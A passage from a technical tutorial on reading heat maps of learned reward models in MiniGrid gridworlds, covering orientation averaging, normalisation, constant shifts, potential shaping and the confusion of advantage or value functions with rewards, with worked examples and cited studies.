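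To see how averaging can do this, take a model with MiniGrid's default view, in which the goal is visible when it is up to six tiles ahead and no more than three to either side. Suppose the model outputs 1 whenever the goal is in view and 0 otherwise. In the running example, where nothing blocks the view, the number of orientations from which the agent can see the goal is as follows:

```
# # # # # # # #
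# 0 0 1 L 1 1 #
# 0 0 1 L 1 1 #
# 1 1 2 2 2 3 #
# 1 1 2 L 2 3 #
# 1 1 2 L 2 3 #
# 1 1 3 L 3 G #
# # # # # # # #
```

Dividing these counts by four gives the mean map, which rises from 0 near the start to 0.75 beside the goal. Even without any noise, this map is misleading because it suggests that the model rewards progress. The model actually gives the full reward for looking at the goal from across the room and no more for getting closer. The maximum map makes this clear, with a value of 1 in 26 of the 30 floor cells and 0 in the other four.

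### Showing where the reductions disagree

Each reduction can hide an error that another would show, so it makes sense to first compute the range (maximum minus minimum) across orientations in every cell. This should exclude poses that can't occur, such as facing up or left on the goal in the running example. If the range is small everywhere compared with the differences a reader is meant to notice, the choice of reduction hardly matters and a mean map will do.

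Noise alone produces some range across a cell's four orientations. If the four errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the range averages about 2.06σ, so a range of 0.2 is unremarkable when σ is 0.1. Retraining the model a few times from different random seeds gives a rough estimate of σ, provided the outputs are on a common scale. If the same orientation scores highest in every retrained model, that preference probably comes from the training data rather than noise, though it may still be wrong.

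The map should show where the range across orientations is large. The compact design of Baur and colleagues' grid maps would adapt well to this. They colour each square by its mean reward and make it smaller as the variance grows. Their variance measures the model's uncertainty, but the same drawing could use the range across orientations instead, so that a small square would show that its colour averages very different values.

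A separate plot by direction is of limited use when a penalty depends on position and direction together, because neither it nor the position map shows the combination. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows the activity of single units inside an agent's network with one heat map over positions and another plot over the angle the agent faced. For the model that penalises facing lava, the direction plot would average over the 30 floor cells and show about −0.17 for facing left or right and −0.03 for facing up or down, which would wrongly suggest a mild penalty for facing sideways in general.

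Four separate panels, one for each orientation, keep the directional information that a combined map loses, and they are easy to produce for a small grid. The running example needs four maps of 36 cells, all with the same colour scale. For the lava penalty, the panel for facing right would have five dark cells just left of the lava, and the panel for facing left would have five just right of it. The panels for facing up and down would each have one dark cell, at the gap. A reader could check all of these against the layout and see that the route through the gap is clear in the direction the agent needs to walk.

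Direction-specific errors do occur in practice. *Argumentative Reward Learning* (2022) used reward heat maps to examine what its models had learned from preferences. A model trained on 100 human preferences had overfitted and gave high reward for moving down near the initial state. Averaging over all directions would have shown that error only as slightly higher reward around the start.

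## What does normalising the values change?

Once the projection has left one number per cell, most plotting code rescales the numbers before turning them into colours. Rescaling makes maps of different models easier to compare by eye, but it can also remove the information that determines whether an agent trained on the model will ever go to the goal.

### Four ways to rescale a map

Let M(c) be the map's value at cell c, with mean μ and standard deviation s over all n cells. Rank 1 is the lowest cell, rank n is the highest, and tied cells share their average rank. The four common rules are min-max scaling, standardising, division by the largest absolute value, and ranking:

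$$z_{\text{min-max}}(c) = \frac{M(c)-\min M}{\max M-\min M} \qquad z_{\text{std}}(c) = \frac{M(c)-\mu}{s}$$

$$z_{\text{abs}}(c) = \frac{M(c)}{\max |M|} \qquad z_{\text{rank}}(c) = \frac{\text{rank}(c)-1}{n-1}$$

| Rule | Keeps zero at zero | Keeps relative distances | One extreme cell flattens the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | No | Yes | Yes |
| Standardising | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest absolute value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
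| Ranking | No | No | No |

Suppose a reward model for the running example gives −1 for entering lava, 0 for entering ordinary floor and 1 for entering the goal, but 9 for entering one rarely visited corner.

| | Lava | Floor | Goal | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Min-max | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Standardised | −0.74 | −0.09 | 0.56 | 5.72 |
| Largest absolute value | −0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 1 |
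| Ranked | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1 |

Min-max scaling would put lava, floor and goal at 0, 0.5 and 1 if the bad corner were left out. The corner compresses all three into the bottom fifth of the scale, where they are hard to tell apart. Ranking the values avoids this but exaggerates small differences. If the corner were normal and the 30 floor cells differed only by tiny errors, ranking would spread them from 0.14 to 0.97.

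Another common fix is to cut the scale off at the 5th and 95th percentiles. It works badly here because the goal is only one cell in 36. The upper limit would be a floor value, and the goal would have the same colour as the brightest floor cells.

The choice among the first three rules often doesn't affect the map's colours. By default, the Python plotting library matplotlib maps the lowest value to one end of the colour scale and the highest to the other, which is min-max scaling. Unless the author sets the colour limits by hand, standardising first or dividing by the largest absolute value changes only the numbers on the colour bar.

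A cell's extreme value can also be correct. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) infer a reward function by watching an agent while it is still learning. Their 7 by 7 grid has a true reward of 20 at the goal and between −5 and −2 elsewhere. Min-max scaling would put every other cell in the lowest 12% of the scale, so a reader could hardly see whether the model had learned which of those cells have lower rewards.

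The paper describes its maps as normalised and scaled but gives no formula, and the choice of formula also affects its error estimates. Sivakumar and colleagues trained the reward network ten times, normalised the results, and mapped the lower and upper bounds of a 95% interval. If they min-max scaled each run separately, the highest cell in each run would be exactly 1. A goal that was always highest would then have an interval of zero width, however much its raw reward varied.

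### Why raw values are hard to compare

Plotting the raw outputs of two models side by side is a poor alternative to normalising, because comparisons between clips don't determine the zero point or scale of the rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that a constant added to every reward cancels out when the clips have equal length, so two models can fit the same choices equally well and differ by any constant. The constant then depends on something other than the feedback, such as the network's random starting weights or a penalty on large outputs. Baur and colleagues, for example, use a training objective that pulls every reward towards zero.

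The scale of the learned rewards depends on how noisy the training formula assumes the raters are. The Bradley-Terry formula often multiplies each clip's summed reward by a factor β, which is larger for more consistent raters. Doubling β and halving every reward gives the same probabilities. In Baur and colleagues' grid experiments, simulated raters compare average rewards per step over 10-step clips with β = 5, which is the same as comparing summed rewards with β = 0.5. Someone who fitted these choices using sums and β = 1 would recover rewards half the true size. If the choices contain no contradictions, larger rewards always make them more probable, so the scale depends on when training stops.

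A rater's beliefs can also affect the constant. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model raters who judge a clip by its rewards plus what they expect to happen afterwards. The resulting reward function measures reward relative to the long-run average the rater expects. Suppose the goal is worth 1 per step and everything else 0. A rater who expects the robot to reach the goal and stay there expects an average of 1, so the goal has a relative reward of 0 and all other cells have −1. If a rater expects the robot to spend only half its time at the goal, the values are 0.5 and −0.5. Both raters want the same thing, but the goal is positive only on the second rater's raw map.

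### When a constant shift is harmless

The data don't determine the constant or the scale, so it seems reasonable to remove both before drawing the map. Baur and colleagues do this separately for each feedback type. They explain that it would not affect policy performance, because multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the optimal policy.

The claim about scaling is right for any episode length, because every return is multiplied by the same number. (An agent that chooses actions with probabilities based on their values, instead of always taking the best, does become more decisive as rewards grow.) The claim about shifts depends on how long episodes last. If an episode has T steps, adding c to each reward changes its return from G to

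$$G' = G + c\left(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\right) = G + c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

When T is the same for every episode, a shift changes all returns by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same is true when episodes never end, where the added amount is c/(1−γ). Baur and colleagues define their problem with infinite trajectories, so their reasoning is valid. Marklund and Van Roy rescale learned rewards on a 5 by 5 grid to run from 0 to 1 before measuring the error. This is also valid, because their robot stays at the goal forever. Sivakumar and colleagues use trajectories of exactly 15 steps, so a shift doesn't change the best policy there either.

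In the running example, however, the agent can end the episode by stepping onto the goal or the lava. Suppose the model gives −0.1 for a step on floor, −1 for lava and 1 for the goal, and γ = 0.99. The table shows the expected discounted return of three plans from the start after adding a constant to every reward.

| Added to every reward | Floor, lava, goal | Wander forever | Fastest route to goal | Straight into lava |
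|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.3, −1.2, 0.8 | −30 | −2.70 | **−1.77** |
| 0 | −0.1, −1, 1 | −10 | **−0.25** | −1.18 |
| +0.2 | 0.1, −0.8, 1.2 | **10** | 2.20 | −0.59 |

With the original rewards, the agent goes to the goal. With 0.2 added to the rewards, it wanders forever instead, which is worth 10. Even an agent standing in front of the goal would not step onto it, since that gives a reward of only 1.2 and ends the episode. With 0.2 subtracted, walking is penalised so heavily that the agent does better to walk straight into the lava on its third step.

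Min-max scaling gives the same map for all three rows, with lava at 0, floor at 0.45 and the goal at 1. Standardising also gives one map for all three rows, as does ranking. Only dividing by the largest absolute value gives different maps, with floor at −0.25, −0.10 and 0.08.

Wandering becomes more attractive than the goal when the floor reward is slightly above zero. Collecting a floor reward of f forever is worth 100f, while the goal is worth f + 1.1 in this example, so wandering is better once f exceeds about 0.011. On a map whose values span 2 units, nobody could see by eye whether the floor is above or below that threshold, so the raw number has to be printed.

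### How often this goes wrong in practice

Knox and colleagues encountered this limitation in grid worlds where episodes could end early. Without a fix, learning from summed rewards performed catastrophically with both synthetic and human preferences. They suggest this may partly explain why researchers so often make every episode the same length.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* traces the problem to loops, which are paths that start and end in the same state. Without discounting, if any loop has a positive total reward, the agent can repeat it for unlimited return and will never end the episode. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always end the episode. The researchers compared an agent that plans ahead using the learned outputs as rewards with one that takes the action with the highest output, which doesn't change when a constant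 is added to every output. The two agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small gridworlds, and the sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted which agent did better in 73 of them.

Loops are easy to find in MiniGrid. Walking into a wall is a loop of one step, and turning left then right is a loop of two. In an undiscounted version of the running example, a positive output on just one of the 24 wall bumps would keep the agent from finishing. A person reviewing the model can query the bumps and turns and check the signs of the outputs, but only before the values are normalised.

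One way to determine the constant during training is to extend clips past the end of the episode, with a reward of zero for each extra step. Suppose the agent reaches the goal on the second step of one three-step clip and is still walking at the end of another. Adding c to every reward before the episode ends raises the first clip's sum by 2c and the second's by 3c, so the shift no longer cancels and the data carry some information about it.

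The same study tested this on 30 gridworlds. Its simulated raters judged each step by how far it fell short of the best available one, so with a correct constant the highest output in every state would be 0. Adding the extra steps moved those outputs closer to 0, but not all the way. The paper is inconsistent about how much this helped agents that planned with the outputs as rewards. Its main text describes a large effect, but a figure caption reports a significant difference for these agents only with 30,000 preferences. The researchers warn that training often introduces an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode, even with the extra steps.

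### PRIOR: forcing rewards to be negative

A more direct fix is to prevent the model from producing positive rewards. Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, test this on an 8 by 8 grid where the agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the bottom right corner quickly. A simulated teacher prefers whichever trajectory stays closer to the goal on average. They require a correct reward structure to be negative everywhere and more negative further from the goal.

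Their method, PRIOR, trains on comparisons as usual but adds two assumptions about which states in a trajectory matter most. One bases a state's importance on how much it helps a separate network predict the trajectory's last state, and the other on how much it helps predict the teacher's choice. The baseline is PEBBLE, an earlier preference-learning algorithm without these assumptions.

With 40 comparisons of 8-step trajectories, PEBBLE's rewards correctly decreased with distance from the goal, but they were wrongly positive everywhere. PRIOR met both criteria and produced a policy that reached the goal. PEBBLE needed 96 comparisons to produce such a policy. With trajectories of only 3 or 5 steps, neither method worked.

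Verma and Metcalf print the maximum over actions in each cell. Taking the maximum hides penalties, but it suits their first criterion, because a negative maximum means that every action in the cell has a negative reward. If they had applied min-max scaling, PEBBLE's map would still have sloped the right way, but it would no longer have shown PEBBLE's most serious fault.

They then forced both methods to give rewards between −1 and 0, with the formula

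$$r = \frac{\tanh(x)-1}{2}$$

where x is the network's unrestricted output. Both now led to the optimal policy. The match to the true reward was still much worse for PEBBLE, at 0.82 against 0.54 for PRIOR, on a correlation-based distance where lower is better. This suggests that PEBBLE's failure to reach the goal came mainly from the sign of its rewards. The distance could not have revealed that, since, as Verma and Metcalf note, it is not sensitive to whether rewards are positive or negative.

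This small experiment uses one simple task and a teacher that makes no mistakes, but it shows that the constant Baur and colleagues could safely discard can determine whether an agent finishes. Negative rewards are safe on this grid because the goal is the only place the agent benefits from reaching quickly. Making the rewards too negative causes a different failure when the grid has lava, as the −0.2 row of the table shows. Forcing the rewards to be negative also builds in the designers' preference for a quick finish, so a negative map from such a model is not evidence that the model learned that preference from the feedback.

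### Choosing the colour scale

Min-max scaling spreads even pure noise across the full colour range. If the 36 cells contain only independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the highest and lowest values differ by about 4.2σ on average. Min-max scaling stretches that difference to run from 0 to 1, whether σ is 0.001 or 10. An untrained network's map would also have one cell at 0 and one at 1.

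The raw range helps to judge whether the colours mean anything. Suppose the training formula uses summed rewards with β = 1, and the map's raw values run from 0.02 to 0.05. Ten steps at the brightest value add up to 0.3 more than ten steps at the darkest, so the formula gives a 57% chance of preferring the brighter clip. The model is close to indifferent between the two, even though min-max normalisation stretches its map across the full colour range.

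Panels for the same model should share one scale. Suppose the outputs for moving forward range from −1 to 1, while those for turning left range from −0.02 to 0.02. If each panel has its own min-max scale, turning left in the cell where its output is highest looks as good as stepping onto the goal. The argument that shifts are harmless doesn't apply here either, even when episodes never end, because separate scaling subtracts a different constant from each action's values. The same applies to panels for different orientations or contexts, such as before and after the agent picks up a key.

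Different models are harder to put on one scale because their raw units differ. Scaling each model separately, as Baur and colleagues do for each feedback type, is reasonable for comparing the shapes of the maps, but a brighter cell in one panel doesn't mean a stronger preference than a dimmer cell in another. Another option is to fix two reference points in every model, such as 0 for the median floor cell and 1 for the goal. A lava cell at −3 would then be three times as far below the floor as the goal is above it. This fails if the model gives the goal and the floor nearly the same reward, because the scaling divides by the difference between them.

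A diverging colour scale has a neutral colour in the middle and contrasting colours at the ends, for example blue through white to red. It makes sense only if the middle represents a meaningful value. When episodes can end early, the best middle is a raw reward of zero. The comparisons do not determine this zero, but it matters in training because the agent collects exactly zero after an episode ends. Red floor cells then have positive reward, so the agent may benefit from lingering. The limits of the scale should be equally far from zero, so that a penalty and a reward of the same size have equally strong colours.

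When episodes have a fixed length or never end, raw zero has no such role, and the value of the median floor cell is a better midpoint for the colour scale. A cell's colour then shows whether the model scores it above or below ordinary floor.

A caption should state:

- the scaling rule, with the raw minimum and maximum, so that a reader can undo it;
- which cells, panels and contexts the minimum and maximum come from, and whether the scaling came before or after the projection;
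- any cut-off at the ends of the scale, and how many cells lie beyond it;
- the raw reward at the neutral colour, and why it is there;
- the value of β, the clip length, and whether the training formula summed or averaged the rewards in a clip;
- the discount factor, whether the agent can end an episode early, and how training treated clips that ended early;
- any limit on the model's outputs, such as a formula that forces them to be negative.

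## Can different maps express the same preferences?

Two reward models can give different outputs for almost every step and still lead to exactly the same behaviour, so a map can look wrong even when the model is correct. A map may also look like a sensible reward when the model has learned something else, such as a value function.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described the main source of harmless differences in 1999. A potential Φ gives every state a number. Potential shaping adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

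$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a trajectory, nearly all of these terms cancel. The agent receives a state's potential on entering it and pays the same amount back on leaving, with the same discount both times. Over T steps, only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If episodes never end, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. Shaping then changes the return by −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same.

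When the agent can end the episode, the final states need a potential of zero. Otherwise the first term would depend on when and where the agent finishes. In the running example, this applies to the goal and the lava. (Adding a constant to every reward amounts to shaping with a constant potential, which breaks this rule, so it can change the agent's behaviour.)

Ng and his co-authors also proved that shaping is the only addition that leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every reward and all environment dynamics. Their proof assumed no knowledge of the dynamics, so the agent might be able to jump from any state to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) extended the result to partial knowledge, such as knowing that the world is a grid but not where its walls are. Someone who knows the dynamics exactly can make other changes to the reward without affecting the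 optimal policies, but those changes may affect them if a wall moves.

### Three maps of one corridor

Take a corridor of three cells: A, B and the goal. The agent gets 1 for entering the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. It can move either way or stay where it is, and γ = 0.9.

If A, B and the goal have potentials of −2, −1 and 0, the step from A to B gets 0 + 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and the step from B to the goal gets 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The rewards along the path change from (0, 1) to (1.1, 2), and the return from A rises from 0.9 to 1.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.9. The difference is 2, which is A's potential with the sign reversed. The last column of the table uses another set of potentials.

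| | No shaping | Potentials −2, −1, 0 | Potentials 0.9, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| B to goal | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.09 |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| B back to A | 0 | −0.8 | −0.19 |
| Return from A, straight to the goal | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Return from A, staying there forever | 0 | 2 | −0.9 |

Going straight to the goal beats staying at A by 0.9 in every column, but the best-action maps look very different. Without shaping, B is bright and A is dark. With the first set of potentials, both cells are bright and B is brighter. With the second set, the map is blank, and a reader might think the model had learned nothing.

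The middle column also rewards the agent for standing still. This is harmless because, with discounting, staying at A forever is worth only 2.

### Searching for the most readable map

If many maps are equivalent, it makes sense to draw the simplest one. Jenner and Gleave do this by searching over potentials. They treat the reward model as a black box, add a shaping term to its outputs, and adjust the potential by gradient descent to minimise a cost J that stands for how hard the result is to read:

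$$\min_{\Phi}\; J(r') \quad\text{where}\quad r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In their gridworlds, the potential is a table with one number per state.

They use two kinds of cost. The first favours sparse rewards, so that the reader has only a few non-zero steps to think about. The second favours smooth rewards, which change little from one step to the next:

$$J_{\text{sparse}} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(r'_t)\right] \qquad J_{\text{smooth}} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(r'_t - r'_{t+1})\right]$$

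Here f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). Counting the non-zero rewards would measure sparsity more directly, but gradient descent can't minimise a count, and noise in a learned model makes nearly every output non-zero. In the gridworlds, the average weights every possible transition equally. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing the user the best result for each cost function, since either property is enough to make a reward readable and neither is necessary.

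The scale of the rewards stays fixed, because otherwise the search could lower the sparsity cost just by shrinking every reward towards zero.

A map with a low sparsity cost isn't necessarily the one a person would have drawn. In the corridor, the absolute values of the five steps' rewards add up to 1 without shaping, 4.2 with the first set of potentials and 0.38 with the second. The sparsity cost with f(x) = |x| is therefore lowest for the last column, which has no positive reward for reaching the goal. This is less likely on a larger grid, because cancelling the goal's reward leaves small penalties on hundreds of floor steps.

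### What the search recovered

Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on hand-made rewards in two 10 by 10 gridworlds. In Goal, the reward is 1 on the top right square and 0 everywhere else. In Path, the reward favours a particular diagonal path to the goal. They made three shaped versions of the Goal reward, using the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of horizontal and vertical steps), the negative of that distance, and random numbers. They also made three shaped versions of the Path reward.

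Using the distance itself as the potential produces an especially misleading map. With γ = 0.9, a step from distance 5 to distance 4 gets a shaping term of 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4, while a step away to distance 6 gets 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 0.4. The model appears to favour moving away from the goal, although the best policy is still to move towards it.

The search turned all the shaped Goal rewards back into something close to a single bright square and left the unshaped reward largely unchanged. It also recovered something similar to the original Path reward from each of its shaped versions, which is harder because the Path reward isn't sparse. The choice between the two forms of f made very little difference.

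Results for learned models were much weaker. Jenner and Gleave trained one set of models on synthetic comparisons and another by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations by training a network to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's. For the models trained on comparisons, the search made the goal somewhat easier to see, but the maps remained very noisy. The models trained on demonstrations differed even more from the true reward, and shaping couldn't remove the difference.

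The remaining noise suggests, as Jenner and Gleave argue, that the models had learned something other than a valid shaped version of the true reward. If a learned model equalled the true reward plus a shaping term, some potential would remove that term completely. The search found such potentials when shaping was the only difference, but it did not find them here.

The noise shows that the models differ from a simple reward in ways that could matter in some environment, but not whether they matter in this one. Agents trained on those models might still perform well, because many errors are too small to change which action is best. Some of the noise might also disappear if one allowed changes that are harmless only under the grid's actual dynamics.

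Shaping preserves the best policy in theory, but it can make that policy easier or harder for a training algorithm to find. An agent trained on the original outputs may therefore behave differently from one trained on the simplified version the reader saw.

### Why mountain car has no complete map

Position and speed vary continuously in mountain car, so Jenner and Gleave could only plot the reward over time, along five episodes of expert driving. For most of these experiments they replaced the table of potentials with a small neural network, and they computed the cost only on transitions sampled from the distribution they used for the plots.

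They trained one model on synthetic comparisons based on the true reward. For a second model, they shaped the true reward with the optimal value function before generating the comparisons, to imitate people who reward progress. The search made both learned rewards noticeably simpler, especially the second, but noise remained. As a check, they applied the search to hand-shaped versions of the true reward. It recovered the true reward up to a constant when the potential was linear, but only simplified the shaped reward when the potential was more complex. They conclude that the noise in the learned models probably reflects real errors.

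A plot along expert episodes doesn't show the reward in places where experts don't drive. The search can even make the reward look simple along those episodes while leaving it complicated elsewhere, because its objective is computed only on those episodes.

### When the model has learned an advantage

So far, the learned function has been a reward with something added. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* argues that training on comparisons often produces an optimal advantage function instead.

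The argument starts with raters' preference for progress. Suppose every step has a reward of −1. In one two-step clip, the agent walks two cells towards the goal, and in another it walks two cells away. Both clips have a reward sum of −2, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose each half the time, but almost anyone would choose the first. The researchers explain this with regret, which measures how much worse the agent's decisions were than the best available ones. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. If people compare regrets instead of reward sums, the same formula predicts that 98% will choose the first clip.

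The regret of a clip is the sum of its steps' optimal advantages with the sign reversed. The optimal advantage of an action compares its value with the value of the best action:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here Q* is the optimal action value and V* is the optimal value of the state. The usual training procedure fits a function whose sums over clips explain people's choices. If people choose by regret, that function is A*, even if the engineers call it a reward function.

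The best-action map of an exact optimal advantage function is blank. The optimal value of a state is the value of its best action, V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s,a), so

$$\max_a A^*(s,a) = \max_a Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = 0$$

This holds in every state, so how the map combines the four orientations doesn't matter. The last column of the corridor table is an example, since 0.9 and 1 are the optimal values of A and B. In practice, the map of a learned version would show only noise around an arbitrary level.

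Other projections do show something, but it is easy to misread. Suppose the true reward in the running example is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. Stepping into lava then has an advantage of −V*(s), because the agent gives up the reward it could still have earned. For the lava tile in the bottom row, the output is −0.31 if the agent steps in from the left, where the goal is 12 steps away, and −0.81 if it steps in from the right, where the goal is 3 steps away. On a map of lowest outputs, the model appears to penalize entering the tile far more from the right than from the left, although the true reward is 0 either way.

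An exact advantage function is still safe to use as a reward. The total reward of any plan is at most 0, and always taking an action with an output of 0 achieves that maximum, so the best policy is to take the action with the highest output. This policy is also the best one under the true reward. The function is the true reward shaped with V* as the potential.

A learned approximation doesn't have a maximum of exactly 0 in every state, and whether the error is positive or negative can decide whether the agent ever finishes. To test whether this was the whole problem, the researchers subtracted each state's highest output from all of that state's outputs. In 90 small gridworlds, agents that planned with the corrected outputs as rewards did exactly as well as agents that took the action with the highest output. The researchers advise against using this correction in practice because it could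 change the best policy if people had in fact compared reward sums.

In another test, agents learned by trial and error in 100 gridworlds. They learned faster with the advantage as their reward than with the true reward, whether the advantage was exact or learned by a model from 100,000 comparisons. The advantage puts all the information about the best action into the immediate reward, so the agent doesn't have to look ahead. This may explain why training on comparisons works well even though the formula describes people poorly. All these comparisons came from simulated raters who judged by regret, so the results apply to people only if they judge that way too, which the tests didn't check.

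### When the model has learned a value

Mistaking a value function for a reward is much more dangerous. Suppose the model's outputs in the corridor are the action values: 0.9 for moving from A to B, 1 for entering the goal, 0.81 for staying at A or going back to it, and 0.9 for staying at B. The best-action map rises towards the goal, but an agent trained on these outputs would stop at B, where it collects 0.9 on every step for a return of 9, instead of entering the goal for a return of 1. Subtracting each cell's own value from these outputs would give the safe column of the table.

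In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that standard training can produce a function of this kind. Like Marklund and Van Roy, they assume that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. Suppose the clips last one step, the two clips in each pair start in the same state, and the reward model's only input is the state. The starting state cancels, so people choose according to the value of the state where each clip ends. The training procedure models those choices as depending on that state's reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

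Even a small share of value in the mixture can be disastrous. Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states. The agent starts in a common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. When it succeeds, it passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 and reaches the goal, which gives a reward of M and sends it back to the common state. With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, an agent that always tries to move on averages about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that the intermediate state gets 1 instead of −1, because it leads to the goal. Under the learned reward, staying in the intermediate state gives 1 per step, while moving on averages about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

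This failure is likely when the agent can't revisit the goal often and can easily stay in a valuable state that has little reward of its own. The running example meets both conditions, since the goal ends the episode and nothing stops the agent from turning in circles next to it. Marklund and colleagues cite a real case from Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed at the top rung indefinitely because the learned reward was high there.

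### Beliefs about walls

The value people attach to a state depends on what they think the agent can do from there. Marklund and Van Roy show this with two simulated people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 by 5 grid and stay there. One knows the walls are solid, while the other thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving one side reappears on the opposite side. The second person gives every other corner a high value because they believe it is one or two steps from the goal.

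The theorem of Marklund and colleagues implies that a state-only model trained on the second person's one-step comparisons would produce a map that is bright in all four corners. Both people have the same goal, and the extra bright corners come from a false belief about walls. A reader who saw only the map would probably conclude that the second person likes corners.

To separate goals from beliefs, Marklund and Van Roy fit two tables at once, one for the reward and one for the value of the state where a clip ends. They trained on three-state clips and left out pairs that ended in the same state to make the problem harder. With about 15,000 comparisons, the error in the reward fell to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and both people's choices led to the same reward function. Learning was much slower when people gave more weight to the future.

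They also work out which training assumptions lead to a reward that matches people's goals, given unlimited data:

| How people judge clips | Trained on reward sums | Trained on advantages | Trained on rewards plus final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward sum | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Rewards plus final value | No | No | Yes |

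In the bottom left entry, people include the final value in their judgement but the training formula doesn't, so the learned reward depends on which pairs of clips they saw. Suppose action a earns 0 and action b earns 0.5 in the same state, but the clips with a end somewhere worth 1 and those with b end somewhere worth −1. If such pairs are common enough in the data, the model scores a above b. Two maps based on the same person's judgements can therefore differ because the engineers chose different clips.

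The wording and presentation of the question also matter. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the rewards of a delivery game on a grid and then asked them to compare paths. Some saw each path's reward sum, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but showing either one moved people's choices significantly towards the measure shown. Training people to judge by one of the two measures also shifted their choices towards it in the same game, but only the training on reward sums still had a clear effect in a new game. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not in others.

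Everyone in these experiments worked from the same reward function, so the differences came from the instructions. The learned model comes closer to an advantage function when people judge by regret, and closer to a reward function when they judge by reward sums. Anyone reading a map should therefore know what question the raters answered.

### Telling shaping, value and proximity apart

A smooth slope towards the goal has at least three possible explanations. It may come from harmless shaping, it may be a value function, or the people giving feedback may want the agent to be near the goal.

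If the model's only input is the state, shaping is an unlikely explanation. A shaping term depends on the potentials at both ends of a step. In a grid where the agent can stay in place by walking into a wall, a single number per state can't reproduce that term unless the potential is constant. Models that also take the action or the next state can be tested for shaping by comparing paths with the same start, end and length. Jenner and colleagues show that pure shaping gives any two such paths the same discounted return, because the potentials in between cancel.

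They also prove that comparing two-step paths is enough if any two steps from the same state can lead to a common state one step later. An ordinary gridworld meets this condition because the agent can step back. MiniGrid doesn't, because an agent that has moved forward must turn twice before it can return, so the test requires longer paths there.

In the running example, let the agent start three cells above the goal, facing down. In the first clip, it walks two cells down, turns around and walks back. In the second, it turns left six times on the spot. Both clips last six steps and end in the starting cell, facing up, and neither touches the goal or lava. Under pure shaping, the two discounted returns are equal. If the model instead outputs the optimal value of each state the agent enters, with γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 3.99 for the first clip and 3.37 for the second. A reward for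 being near the goal would also give the first clip a higher return.

The model's outputs can't be used to distinguish those last two explanations, because a value function and a wish for proximity may produce the same numbers. People's preferences between the same two clips can be. Both clips leave the agent in the same state, so its prospects are the same and the final value cancels. People who only want a quick arrival therefore have no reason to prefer either clip, while people who like the agent to be near the goal should choose the first.

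| Source of the slope | Model's returns for the two clips | People's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping, including an advantage function | Equal | Evenly split |
| Value mistaken for reward | First clip higher | Evenly split |
| Real preference for proximity | First clip higher | First clip preferred |

One pair isn't enough in practice, because a noisy model will never give exactly equal returns and a rater may dislike the spinning for reasons unrelated to the goal. Several such pairs, in different parts of the grid, would average out some of the noise and reduce the influence of any single odd-looking clip.

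Such pairs are also useful as training data. Marklund and Van Roy found that the reward was faster to learn when all clips ended in the same state, and the benefit was largest when people gave the future a lot of weight.

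## Why are goal cells and rarely visited cells the least reliable parts of the map?

Anyone reading the map assumes that feedback shaped the reward model's outputs. This assumption is weakest in goal cells, which most readers check first, and in cells that the training data rarely covered.

### The goal's reward may appear beside the goal

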